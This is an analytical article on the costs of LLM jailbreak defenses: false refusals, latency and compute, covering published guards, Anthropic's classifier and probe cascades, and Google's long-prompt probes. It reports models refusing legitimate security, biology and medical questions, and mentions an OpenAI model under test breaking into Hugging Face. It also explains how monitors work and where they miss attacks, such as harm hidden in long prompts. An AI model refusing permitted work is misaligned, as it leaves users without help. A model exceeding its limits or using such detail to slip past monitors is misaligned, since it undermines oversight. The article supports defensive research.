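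The table compares GPT-4 Turbo with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Prompt adversarial tuning adds a short text that a search program has optimized to encourage the model to refuse harmful requests. Configurable Safety Tuning retrains the model on artificial examples of safe behavior. Mai and colleagues tested Configurable Safety Tuning only on Llama 3.

| Defense | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-4 false refusals | Llama 3 accuracy | Llama 3 false refusals |
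|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 9% | 66% | 19% |
| Perplexity filter | 77% | 9% | 66% | 19% |
| SmoothLLM, two copies | 77% | 12% | 65% | 36% |
| Self-Reminder | 82% | 22% | 64% | 76% |
| Prompt adversarial tuning | 80% | 6% | 58% | 58% |
| In-context defense | 82% | 13% | 64% | 75% |
| Configurable Safety Tuning | not tested | not tested | 62% | 95% |

GPT-4 performed much better than Llama 3 with the defenses. Its accuracy rose with the three that add text to the prompt, and Mai and colleagues observed that it also wrote 34 percent more reasoning. A more capable model may be better at following a safety instruction without applying it to everything. But prompt adversarial tuning lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 19 percentage points and raised its false refusals by 31, while reducing attack success by only 0.2 percent.

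On Llama 3, retraining caused more false refusals than any other defense. Configurable Safety Tuning raised the false refusal rate from 19 to 95 percent, and attack success also rose, by an average of 1 percent. Attacks had succeeded less than 5 percent of the time without the defense, so it could not have lowered that rate by much.

A defense can also make a model refuse for reasons unrelated to the user's question. With the in-context defense, Llama 2 refused 91 percent of the harmless prompts, and Mai and colleagues found that it was often refusing the harmful example that the defense had inserted. Answer format can similarly distort accuracy scores. Retraining with a method called Safe Unlearning raised one Mistral model's accuracy from 18 to 50 percent, mainly because the retrained model gave its answers in the format the test required.

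Mai and colleagues combine accuracy, resistance to attack and freedom from false refusals into a single score, the cube root of their product. The undefended models scored 0.63 and the best defense 0.65. This suggests that the defenses' benefits and drawbacks nearly cancel out, but only if all three measures matter equally. A company worried about biological weapons would give resistance to attack more weight than one selling a homework assistant. The scores also aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers tested each retraining method on only one or two models.

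All the models in both comparisons are old by 2026 standards, and most are small. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the largest commercial models, which have their own safety systems, may behave differently. Newer generations have often refused fewer harmless prompts. On OR-Bench's hard subset, Cui and colleagues found that refusals fell from 99.8 percent with Claude 2.1 to 43.8 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 96 percent with Llama 2 70B to 3 percent with Llama 3.1 70B. But refusals by Google's models rose, from 9.7 percent with Gemini 1.0 Pro to 88 percent with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

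Adding a defense to a newer model could undo some of that improvement. Cui and colleagues instructed four models that were recent in 2024 to be both helpful and safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo then refused about 35 percent more harmful prompts and 55 percent more harmless ones, while Mistral Large refused about 20 percent more harmful prompts and only 10 percent more harmless ones. A developer therefore can't use the undefended models' low refusal rates to predict what will happen after adding a defense.

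### Whose requests get refused

People who work to prevent harm often have to ask about it in detail. Mai and colleagues give the example of a question about the basics of a NOP sled, a technique for exploiting errors in how a program handles memory. Llama answered the question without a jailbreak defense but refused with one. Students of computer security learn about such techniques to protect against them.

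In 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, called the delays that such refusals cause a "safety penalty". An analyst whose model refuses to decode malicious software or explain a working exploit has to do the work by hand, sometimes during an attack. Talos argues that attackers don't face the same delay, because they can use openly available models with fewer restrictions.

In July 2026, an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Talos, which uses this as its main example, Hugging Face asked its usual commercial model to help investigate, but the model refused, and staff lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open model. Talos is reporting another company's experience and doesn't say whether the refusal came from the model's training or from a separate detector. The account appears in an opinion piece that urges security teams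 to control their own models. It shows that a false refusal can slow an emergency response, but not how often this happens.

Biologists face the same kind of error. A question about how a virus enters human cells might come from a vaccine researcher or from someone who wants to make the virus more dangerous, and the prompt may not be enough to tell which. OpenAI has warned of longer waits in biology and cybersecurity, so at least the delay falls particularly on these fields.

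Zhang and colleagues point out that refusals on medical, legal and mental-health questions can do more harm to people who have no other source of help. Specialists often have colleagues, manuals or other software to turn to. Someone without these who asks which drugs are dangerous to combine may give up after a refusal, and the operator may never learn that the refusal was a mistake.

### Remedies for a wrong refusal

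A customer can send refused prompts to another model, as Hugging Face did. Talos suggests automating this with a gateway, a program that checks the main model's replies and forwards any refused prompt to a smaller model without the same restrictions. The customer can still use the stronger model for most tasks, and a refusal adds only the time spent on the failed attempt. But the customer has to maintain a second model, whose answer may be worse or based on a different interpretation of the prompt.

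The gateway can't distinguish correct refusals from false ones. If it forwards every refused prompt, it also forwards the harmful ones, so the customer needs its own controls on who can use the gateway. An attacker could build the same gateway, but would gain access only to the weaker model's abilities.

A company can also avoid the provider's checks by running an open model itself. Talos says that getting the processors can take months and that few security teams have the expertise. Renting dedicated servers is easier, but they are often scarce, and shared ones may again be subject to the provider's filters. Talos also proposes that companies in the same industry fund a shared model, though they would have to agree on rules for its use and might all need it during the same attack.

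The provider can also verify who its users are. A laboratory or security company could submit evidence of its work and receive access with looser thresholds on the relevant subjects. In the example at the start of this section, suppose that half of the 50,000 daily false refusals affect specialists who send 1 percent of the traffic. These specialists would have 2.5 percent of their harmless requests refused. If the provider verified the accounts behind 80 percent of the specialists' false refusals and exempted them from the detector, it would prevent 20,000 false refusals a day without changing its checks on anyone else.

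Verification can also fail. A thief could take over a verified account, or a trained specialist could misuse one, and such a person may be more dangerous than most of the attackers the detector stops. The provider can limit this risk by exempting an account only from checks on the subjects its user needs, and by continuing to record and review its requests. Students and independent researchers may still have trouble proving that their work is legitimate.

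A provider could also pass a flagged request to one of its weaker models instead of refusing it. A harmless user would still get some help, while an attacker would not get the stronger model's knowledge. This works only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability. A scientist who pays for the best model might also get a worse answer without knowing why, unless the service says it has switched models.

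A model can answer some borderline questions usefully while leaving out the dangerous part, so Cui and colleagues call the choice between answering and refusing a "false binary". If a shopkeeper asks about common shoplifting methods, for example, the model can explain what to watch for without giving detailed instructions that a thief could use. A detector that only allows or blocks requests can't write such an answer, so the developer has to train the model itself to do it.

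## What papers test and what operators tolerate

Academic papers usually report false refusals in whole percentage points, while Anthropic's researchers considered 0.38 percent limiting. Academic researchers also often measure a defense's delay and computation on a few short prompts with nobody else using the server, but an operator needs to know how it behaves on a busy server that handles mostly harmless requests.

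### Five prompts on an empty server

*DOUBTPROBE* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense in which a language model sorts a prompt's content into a structured outline, rebuilds the prompt from the outline alone, and compares the result with the original. If a jailbreak has hidden a harmful request in code or symbols, part of that request should be missing from the rebuilt prompt. A separate check judges the original prompt directly, and the service blocks the prompt if either check flags it.

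The defense runs while the served model writes its answer, and the service holds the answer back until the defense returns a result. Yin and colleagues report that the defense adds 5 percent to the response time. They timed five harmless instructions from AlpacaEval and five plainly harmful requests, running each prompt three times. The server handled one request at a time.

Fifteen runs of each kind are too few to measure how long the slowest 1 percent of requests take. They also amount to little more than five independent measurements, because the repeats used the same prompts at a setting that removes most of the randomness from the model's answers.

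Testing on an empty server is a bigger limitation. The defense makes at least four extra calls to the same 72-billion-parameter model that answers the user. On a busy machine, these calls would take up places in the batch. If the outline and the rebuilt prompt are each as long as the original, the four calls add $0.064 to a $0.01 request with a 1,000-token prompt and a 300-token answer, at the list prices used earlier. That is a 640 percent increase, even without counting the calls' instructions. With a 50-token prompt and the same answer length, the increase is 52 percent.

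Long prompts also make the delay harder to hide. At 80 tokens a second, writing a 1,000-token outline and a 1,000-token reconstruction takes 25 seconds, while the 300-token answer takes less than four. This problem doesn't show up in tests with short instructions like AlpacaEval's. The service also shows nothing until the verdict, so users wait longer for the first word, and a comparison of total response times doesn't measure that wait.

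The comparison with other defenses is also uneven, because Yin and colleagues reached the Llama Guard models through an outside company's API and ran everything else on their own server. Llama Guard's times therefore include the network and the company's queue. Llama Guard 4 added 50 percent to the response time, ten times as much as DoubtProbe, although it is a much smaller model.

### Timing only the attacks

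*Capability-Routed Guard* (Liu, Wu and Sakuma, 2026) proposes a defense that customers can add to commercial reasoning models from outside. A smaller model works out what the user is really asking for and rates the risk. The system refuses high-risk requests, passes ambiguous ones to the main model with a limit on its reasoning, and passes the rest on normally. It then checks the main model's answer against the task the smaller model identified.

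Liu and colleagues report the delay only for harmful prompts that the defense handled successfully. They explain that their attack programs stop as soon as they succeed, so the total time per attack would make a weak defense look fast. That is a good reason not to time whole attacks, but it doesn't explain the lack of timings for harmless prompts. The defense blocked many of the harmful prompts before they reached the main model, which saved most of the usual response time.

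Suppose the main model takes 10 seconds to answer, and the smaller model takes 2 seconds to check the request and 1 second to check the answer. With the defense, a blocked attack takes 2 seconds instead of 10, and a harmless request takes 13. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, the average is almost exactly 13 seconds.

Wang and colleagues found in their survey that several guards that check the prompt added no delay under attack, or shortened the response time, because they stopped the model from writing an answer. On harmless prompts from AlpacaEval and OR-Bench, most of the guards they timed added no more than half a second.

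Both new defenses also have false refusal rates that an operator might not accept. With DoubtProbe, the model refused 2.2 percent of AlpacaEval's ordinary instructions, compared with 0.1 percent without a defense. Yin and colleagues consider this rate moderate, but it is almost six times the rate that Anthropic's researchers called limiting.

With Capability-Routed Guard, refusals by Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 1.3 to 2.5 percent on MT-Bench, a set of general conversations. These percentages are consistent with an increase from one refusal to two in 80 conversations. A test of that size can't distinguish a false refusal rate of 0.1 percent from one of 1 percent.

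### What Google's error weights imply

Developers that publish their methods start from the errors they are willing to accept. Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers to refuse 0.1 percent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then recorded a month of traffic to Claude. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold for a Gemini probe by minimizing a weighted average of its error rates:

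score = sum of (weight × error rate) ÷ sum of weights

False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as 10 points of missed attacks in one test set, or 25 points of false alarms on security questions.

These weights apply to rates rather than numbers of requests, so they show more concern about attacks than they may seem to. Suppose that a million requests include 1,000 attacks, all of the same kind. Under these weights, one point of false alarms (about 10,000 harmless requests) is as bad as ten points of missed attacks (100 attacks), so missing one attack is as bad as raising 100 false alarms. If the million requests include only ten attacks, missing one is as bad as raising 10,000 false alarms.

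Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold using data that contained no harmless security questions, so the weight of 2 affects only the final score by which they compare detectors. They say they want almost no false alarms on ordinary requests but can accept occasional ones on security questions.

The researchers originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 because the resulting probes missed too many. The table compares the two weightings for the probe design they selected.

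| Error on the test data | Missed attacks weighted 1 | Missed attacks weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 1.64% | 11.48% |
| Plainly worded attacks missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 39.38% | 26.25% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 69.61% | 42.46% |

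The higher weight roughly halved the share of plainly worded attacks that the probe missed, but false alarms on ordinary requests and security questions more than tripled. The 0.7 percent may overstate the false alarm rate across all traffic, because the ordinary requests in this test were all about coding, which resembles cyberattacks more than most conversation does. In Google's cascade, a language model would also recheck uncertain cases, but requests with the highest probe scores count as attacks without a recheck.

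At a false alarm rate of 6.71 percent, a security specialist who asks 30 questions a day would have about two of them flagged. If such questions make up 1 percent of traffic and the probe flags 0.7 percent of everything else, the overall false alarm rate is 0.76 percent, so a developer that watches only that rate would hardly notice the specialists' problem.

False flags remain a problem even when the detector is a full language model. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3 percent of the ordinary coding requests but 14.09 percent of the harmless security questions.

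### Specialized guards and general models

An operator can buy or download a guard trained for safety, or give a general model a short instruction to judge whether a text is harmful. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) compare 33 such detectors from 17 developers. None of the three researchers sells guards, and they point out that another index reporting delay comes from a guard vendor whose own products lead most of its categories.

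The content moderation tests ran the detectors on 1,100 openly harmful prompts and 300 clearly harmless ones. The tests were repeated for a total of five runs, and time and cost were measured separately, one prompt at a time. The table shows some of the results.

| Detector | Type | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Time per prompt | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
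| Qwen3Guard, 8B | Specialized | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | $0.129 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s | $0.064 |
| Ministral 3B | General | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 s | $0.029 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 s | $0.49 |
| Lakera Guard | Specialized | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 s | free tier |

The best specialized guards catch about as many harmful prompts as the best general models and are faster. The median specialized guard was about five times as fast as the median general model. Part of that difference is network delay, because Waibl and colleagues ran many of the specialized guards on their own hardware and reached the general models through APIs. Among systems reached through an API, the specialized guards were still about three times as fast.

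Measuring cost one prompt at a time can be misleading. In that test, Qwen3Guard cost twice as much per prompt as gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model. When the researchers ran Qwen3Guard on prompts in batches, its cost fell from $0.129 to $0.004 per 1,000 prompts, about a sixteenth of gpt-oss-120b's. The gpt-oss-120b figure was an API price from a commercial provider, which presumably batches requests already.

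This may be why the researchers' conclusions about cost changed. In the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Waibl and colleagues covered 28 systems and described specialized guards as 5 to 10 times faster and about 10 times cheaper for content moderation. In the fuller version, they say cost depends more on how an operator runs the detector than on whether it is specialized.

General models did better than specialized guards at detecting jailbreaks. The researchers disguised harmful and harmless requests with 13 techniques, such as role-play, encoded text and pictures made of characters, and added three existing collections of jailbreaks. The median specialized guard flagged 50.4 percent of the disguised harmless requests, compared with 14.2 percent for the median general model. Lakera Guard caught 95.3 percent of the attacks but flagged 81.9 percent of the harmless requests,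 while GPT-5.2 caught 90.5 percent and flagged 15.9 percent. The specialized guards seem to react to the disguise rather than the request.

Whether an operator should worry about this depends on its customers. Few people have an innocent reason to send a question as ASCII art, so blocking all such prompts would cause few complaints. Innocent uses of role-play and of questions wrapped in code are much more common.

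Specialized detectors were better than general models at catching prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model will read. PIGuard caught 92.1 percent of these attacks and flagged 0.3 percent of the harmless prompts, while no general model caught more than 69.2 percent. The researchers had asked the general models to look for harm, so asking them to look for planted instructions instead might narrow the gap.

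Newer or larger general models mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4 percent of the harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, compared with 25.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both caught about 77 percent of the attacks. Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash in their defense with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts fell from 12.0 to 3.2 percent, while the success rate of one attack fell only from 12 to 9 percent. They kept Flash as the default because it offered a better balance of cost and delay.

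Even BELLS-O can't show that a detector meets an operator's limit on false refusals. A detector that flags none of 300 harmless prompts could still have a true false-positive rate as high as 1.3 percent, 13 times Anthropic's 0.1 percent target. The test also excludes borderline prompts, which most often cause false refusals.

### How a ranking depends on its weights

Wang and colleagues surveyed a different set of guards, mostly published by academic groups. They tested 13 versions against nine kinds of attack on two older open models. They measured delay, extra memory, false positives, attack success and the share of attacks that got past the guard. They scaled each measure from 0 to 1 and ranked the guards by the average.

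Meta's Prompt Guard came first because it was fast, needed almost no memory and flagged few harmless prompts. But it let about 60 percent of the attacks through and relied on the served model to refuse them. The version of GuardReasoner that checks answers, which reasons before giving a verdict, came eleventh. It let the smallest share of attacks through but scored zero for both delay and memory.

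An operator with spare hardware might care only about attack success and false positives. Averaging only those two scaled scores moves GuardReasoner from eleventh place to first, at 0.94 compared with Prompt Guard's 0.86. Waibl and colleagues avoid combining their measures because a single score can obscure which detector fits a particular service.

A detector's type doesn't determine its speed either. When Zizzo and colleagues timed detectors, Vicuna, a general model, classified prompts about twice as fast as Granite Guardian, a specialized guard.

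### Why tolerances differ between products

The refusal rates and computing overhead that Anthropic and OpenAI have published describe particular systems and launches, not general limits. Companies that sell guards may recommend a maximum delay. Without evidence of how users react to slower checks, that maximum may reflect the speed of the vendor's product more than the delay customers will accept.

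Waibl and colleagues point out that high-volume moderation, agents and overnight processing need different detectors. Their measurements let readers estimate some of the differences.

A free chat service earns little or nothing from each request, so small costs matter. Checking 100 million prompts a day would cost about $49,000 a day with GPT-5.2, and about $400 a day with Qwen3Guard run on batched prompts. After a false refusal, a user can usually rephrase the question, but can also switch to another service at no cost.

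The operator of a **paid interface** can include the check in the price. Using GPT-5.2 for the check would add about 5 percent to the cost of a $0.01 request. But false refusals may do more damage, because the customer is often a program that can't rephrase a refused request. If an insurer sent a million claims through the model, a false refusal rate of 0.1 percent would leave 1,000 of them unprocessed.

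An **agent**, a model that carries out a task in many steps, accumulates delay and false alarms. If it makes 50 calls in sequence and each waits for a check, Qwen3Guard adds 9.5 seconds to the task and GPT-5.2 adds 52. With a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent per call and independent errors, 4.9 percent of harmless tasks would trigger at least one false alarm. At 0.7 percent, the rate of Google's probe on ordinary coding requests, 30 percent would. The true figures are probably lower, as with repeated checks on one answer. However, a single false alarm near the end of a task can waste all the earlier work.

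A developer may accept a slow, strict check in a high-risk field because it affects few people. Suppose that 0.5 percent of a general service's requests concern dangerous biology, and that a check on those requests takes one second and wrongly refuses 5 percent of them. Across all traffic, the check adds an average of 5 milliseconds per request and wrongly refuses 0.025 percent of requests. If the same company sells a version for biology laboratories, nearly every request may need the check, which would then wrongly refuse about 5 percent of all requests.

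A company that has a model sort old documents overnight can ignore a delay of several seconds per document, but it would still care about the cost of the check and about documents the model wrongly refuses to process.

### The case for controlled tests

Academic researchers have good reason to test defenses under artificial conditions, since comparing two methods requires running both on the same prompts, model and hardware. Yin and colleagues alternated between methods during timing tests so that changes in the server's load wouldn't favor one of them. On a live service, a defense could look slow only because traffic was heavy that hour.

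University researchers also have no customers, and companies can't hand over private conversations. Public benchmarks at least let others repeat a test. Nobody outside Google can rerun the probes on the user traffic that Kramár and colleagues sampled, so outsiders have to trust the error rates Google reports.

But controlled conditions don't help if researchers set up one of the methods incorrectly. In tests by Yin and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 caused 83.4 percent of AlpacaEval's instructions to be refused. Min and colleagues found that it flagged 1.37 percent of an equally large set from the same benchmark. When Liu and colleagues added it to Gemini 2.5 Pro, refusals rose by only 2.6 percentage points, even though their XSTest prompts sound much more dangerous than AlpacaEval's. The most likely explanation is that Yin's team ran Llama Guard incorrectly or misread its verdicts, which would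 make their own defense look better by comparison.

Lack of access to live traffic also explains only some of the gaps. Researchers can still send 100 requests at once to their own server and report how long the slowest 1 percent take. They can time harmless prompts as well as attacks. Kramár and colleagues created prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens by combining coding requests with public software, and a group with a smaller budget could build 20,000-token prompts the same way.

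Larger tests for false alarms are affordable too. At the rate in BELLS-O, running Qwen3Guard on 10,000 short prompts costs about $1.30 even without batching. Researchers could take the prompts from WildChat and read the flagged ones to decide which were harmful. If none of the flags were mistakes, they could be 95 percent confident that the false alarm rate on such prompts was below about 0.03 percent.

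Other facts are available only to operators, such as how many of their requests are attacks and how many users leave after a false refusal. Operators could publish these figures without releasing any conversations, and researchers could then choose error weights that reflect a real service.

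## How Anthropic and Google cut the cost

Anthropic and Google have described their detectors in enough detail to show what used the computation and how they removed most of it. Anthropic's work is better documented because its researchers published an early version that needed a lot of computation, and then each step they took to reduce it.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype designed for protection rather than convenience. Two classifiers trained from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one for prompts and one for answers, guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself. The prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

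For the next version, Anthropic trained the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. It also expanded the written list of harmless content that it uses to generate training examples. The list includes subjects close to the forbidden ones, such as the chemistry of cooking and batteries. Adding examples from this list improved detection by more than 40 percent at a fixed limit on false alarms, because a classifier that recognizes ordinary chemistry can use a lower threshold for flagging everything else.

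Sharma and colleagues estimated the added computation from API prices instead of measuring it. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, the average input was 19,323 tokens long and the average answer 607. The inputs are presumably so long because each request includes the earlier conversation and any attached files. At the time, Anthropic charged $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written for Sonnet, and $0.80 per million read for Haiku. For a million exchanges, that gives:

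answering: 19,323 × $3 + 607 × $15 = $67,074

checking: (19,323 + 607) × $0.80 = $15,944

overhead: 15,944 ÷ 67,074 = 23.8 percent

The published figure for added computing is 23.7 percent. The same calculation with Sonnet-sized classifiers, which the prototype used, gives 89 percent, so most of the reduction comes from using a smaller model. If Sonnet also wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, checking would take as much computing as answering.

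The estimate assumes that the classifiers' instructions are cached and that the answer classifier reads each answer once, after it is complete. In a live service, the classifier has to read the answer as the model writes it, which probably takes more processor time.

The new classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. According to Anthropic's announcement, the increase was not statistically significant. But a filter that only blocks requests can't lower the refusal rate, so the sample was too small to measure the increase well, and the lack of significance isn't evidence of no increase. If the classifiers caused all 19 refusals, the true increase was probably between 0.23 and 0.59 points.

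This figure applies to classifiers that screened only for chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the same methods with a list that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74 percent.

Chemists would have noticed the classifiers more than other users. Of 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, Claude itself refused 3.6 percent and the classifiers blocked another 3.4 percent. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general academic exam, and 26 percent of those in GPQA, which are written for specialists. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while catching the same share of attacks, so some of the false refusals came from using a small model to save computation.

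### One classifier for the prompt and the answer

Because the two classifiers worked separately, the one that judged answers could miss coded language, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which first judges the prompt, then judges the prompt and answer together as the model writes the answer. They didn't need a new training method, because the existing prompt classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

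The exchange classifier was harder to fool, but it needed 50 percent more computation than the two classifiers it replaced, because a Haiku-sized model now checked both the prompt and the answer. In the older system, a smaller model had checked the answer.

An increase of 50 percent is surprising, because answers made up only about 3 percent of the tokens in the 2025 sample. A possible explanation is that the classifier has to process the answer in small batches as it appears. This uses the processor much less efficiently than processing the text all at once, and the 2025 estimate didn't account for that inefficiency.

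### Two stages

Cunningham and colleagues next turned the system into a cascade, in which a small classifier passes about 10 percent of traffic to a second one based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The first classifier costs about one third as much to run. If running the second on all traffic costs 1, the cascade costs

0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The first stage accounts for 77 percent of this (0.33 ÷ 0.43), so sending fewer exchanges to the second stage would save little. Halving the share sent from 10 to 5 percent would reduce the total from 0.43 to 0.38, while halving the first stage's computation would reduce it to 0.27.

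In a two-stage system, the second classifier checks only the exchanges that the first one flags, so the first needs a low threshold to avoid missing attacks. Cunningham and colleagues set it to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests. The resulting false alarms require extra computation but rarely lead to refusals, because the second stage clears nearly all of them. The system refused 0.036 percent of traffic, or about one in 280 of the exchanges that reached the second stage.

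The new system needed 5.4 times less computation than the old exchange classifier. Most of the reduction came from switching to the newer Haiku 4.5 version of that classifier and better-optimized software, which together cut computation threefold. The cascade cut it by a further factor of 1.8, compared with the 2.3 (1 ÷ 0.43) predicted by the simple formula. This difference isn't alarming, because the published shares are rounded and suspicious exchanges may be longer than average.

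### Reading the model's own signals

To make the first stage cheaper, Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with an activation probe. A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for the next one to use. These numbers, called activations, reflect what the model has worked out about the text so far. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

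score = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂ + … + b

probability of harm = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the activations, w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, and b is a constant. A score of 0 means a probability of 50 percent, and a score of 4 means 98 percent.

In the researchers' example, the probe takes 4,096 numbers from each of 46 layers. It performs one multiplication and one addition for each number, or about 377,000 operations per token (2 × 46 × 4,096). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe avoids that work because the served model has already processed the text.

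Cunningham and colleagues tested probes on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. The probe that used all the layers missed the fewest attacks, and those limited to fewer layers did consistently worse. The best probe outperformed the small first-stage classifier and nearly matched the one based on Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is one reason not to let it refuse requests by itself.

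### Teaching a probe to judge unfinished text

The probe scores every token, so it can raise an alarm while the model is still writing. But each training example has only one label for the whole exchange, and standard training compares the score at every token with that label. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory safety, and only one goes on to explain how to make a nerve agent. The shared paragraph is labeled harmful in one example and harmless in the other, so the probe learns to give it a 50 percent probability of harm.

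The probe's training deals with this in two ways. The first is smoothing, which replaces each token's score with the average over the last 16 tokens. Suppose one odd word scores 8 and the 15 tokens before it score −2. The word alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9 percent, but the average is −1.4, which gives 20 percent. A harmful passage scores high for many tokens in a row, so it still raises the average.

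The other change gives tokens unequal weights in training:

weight of a token = e^(its smoothed score) ÷ sum of e^(smoothed score) over all tokens

Tokens that the probe scores as harmful get nearly all the weight, and those it scores as harmless get almost none. The penalty determines how strongly training corrects the probe. For each token, it is −ln of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label.

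| Example | Penalty with equal weights | Penalty with unequal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer: first half scores −4, second half scores 4 | 2.02 | 0.02 |
| Harmless answer: one token in 100 scores 4, the rest −4 | 0.06 | 3.89 |

In the harmful answer, the probe correctly classified the opening as harmless and flagged the harm when it appeared. Equal weights would penalize it heavily for the opening, while the unequal weights hardly penalize it at all. In the harmless answer, the probe made one mistake. Equal weights would average that mistake over 100 tokens, leaving almost no penalty, but the unequal weights penalize it more because a single alarm can stop the answer in a live service.

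Kavumba and colleagues train their streaming guard to predict harm when the opening of an answer suggests it will follow. Anthropic trains its probe to flag an answer only once the harm appears, which should flag fewer harmless answers but gives the service less warning.

In the tests, smoothing and unequal weights each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best. Averaging over many more or many fewer than 16 tokens made the probe worse. Cunningham and colleagues also tried gradually shifting training toward the highest score reached so far, a method from the 2025 answer classifier, but it did not work as well.

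At run time, they replace the 16-token average with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so the server stores only one number per answer instead of the last 16 scores.

### Combining the probe with a classifier

The final system runs the probe on everything and sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, it combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

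Keeping the probe's score is useful because the two detectors tend to make different mistakes. The probe and the Haiku classifier ranked the recorded jailbreak attempts less similarly than the two separate classifiers did. Combining a probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. The researchers chose the weights using the same attacks they tested on, which slightly favors the combinations, but equal weights did almost as well.

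Out of 100,000 exchanges, the final system would send 5,500 to the classifier and flag 50. The table compares its computation and refusals with those of the earlier systems. Computation is shown relative to that of the older pair of classifiers.

| System | Relative computation | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
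| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last reduction in computation follows from the earlier figures. The cascade's second stage used 6.4 of the 27.8 units (23 percent) to check 10 percent of traffic. Checking 5.5 percent should therefore take 3.5 units, which is the published total. The probe adds too little computation to change that figure.

Cunningham and colleagues report an even larger saving in computation, a hundredfold, from a similar combination on the recorded jailbreaks. That saving is relative to running the small classifier on everything, and it was measured on a fixed dataset, so the 3.5 figure is a better guide to a live service.

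### What the percentages compare

The 3.5 in the table means 3.5 percent of the compute the older classifiers needed, not 3.5 percent of the compute needed to run Claude. Anthropic puts the overhead on the model itself at roughly 1 percent "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic".

The percentage would be higher for a cheaper model. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose list price per token was a fifth of Opus 4's. If prices roughly follow computation, the same checks would add around 5 percent to Sonnet 4.5. That is still far below 23.7 percent, but the reduction from 2025 looks closer to fivefold than 24-fold.

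Anthropic also describes the 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop in refusals, from the 0.38 of 2025. The two figures measure different things:

- The 0.38 is an increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The 0.05 percent is a flag rate from a month of shadow deployment.
- The 2025 classifiers looked only for chemical weapons. The 2026 system's rules also cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which should make it flag more.
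- The classifiers guarded different models, and the researchers set their thresholds by different rules.

A fairer comparison is with the older design as Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it, which refused 0.073 percent of requests. The final system refused 0.050 percent, about a third less. However, the cascade had refused only 0.036 percent. At 100 million requests a day, the final system would refuse 14,000 more requests daily than the cascade.

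Even these rates may come from different kinds of traffic. The researchers say in an appendix that they measured refusals in the first week after each system's deployment, but they describe a whole month for the final system. Differences of one or two hundredths of a percentage point could reflect what users asked about, but the fall in computation is much too large to explain that way.

### Google and the million-token prompt

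Google started with probes, so its main problem was accuracy on long prompts rather than the computing power needed to run a large classifier. Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts up to about a million tokens. An attacker can place one harmful sentence among hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code.

The simplest probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so the harmless code drowns out the harmful sentence. An attention probe, a more elaborate design from earlier research, learns which tokens deserve more weight:

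score = sum of (weight × token score) ÷ sum of weights

This helps less as prompts get longer. If the probe gives one telling token 148 times the weight of any other, that token contributes 13 percent of the final score in a 1,000-token prompt but less than 0.02 percent in a 900,000-token prompt.

Taking the highest score instead of an average solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. The probe scores every token, so in a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens, one mistakenly high score is enough to trigger a false alarm.

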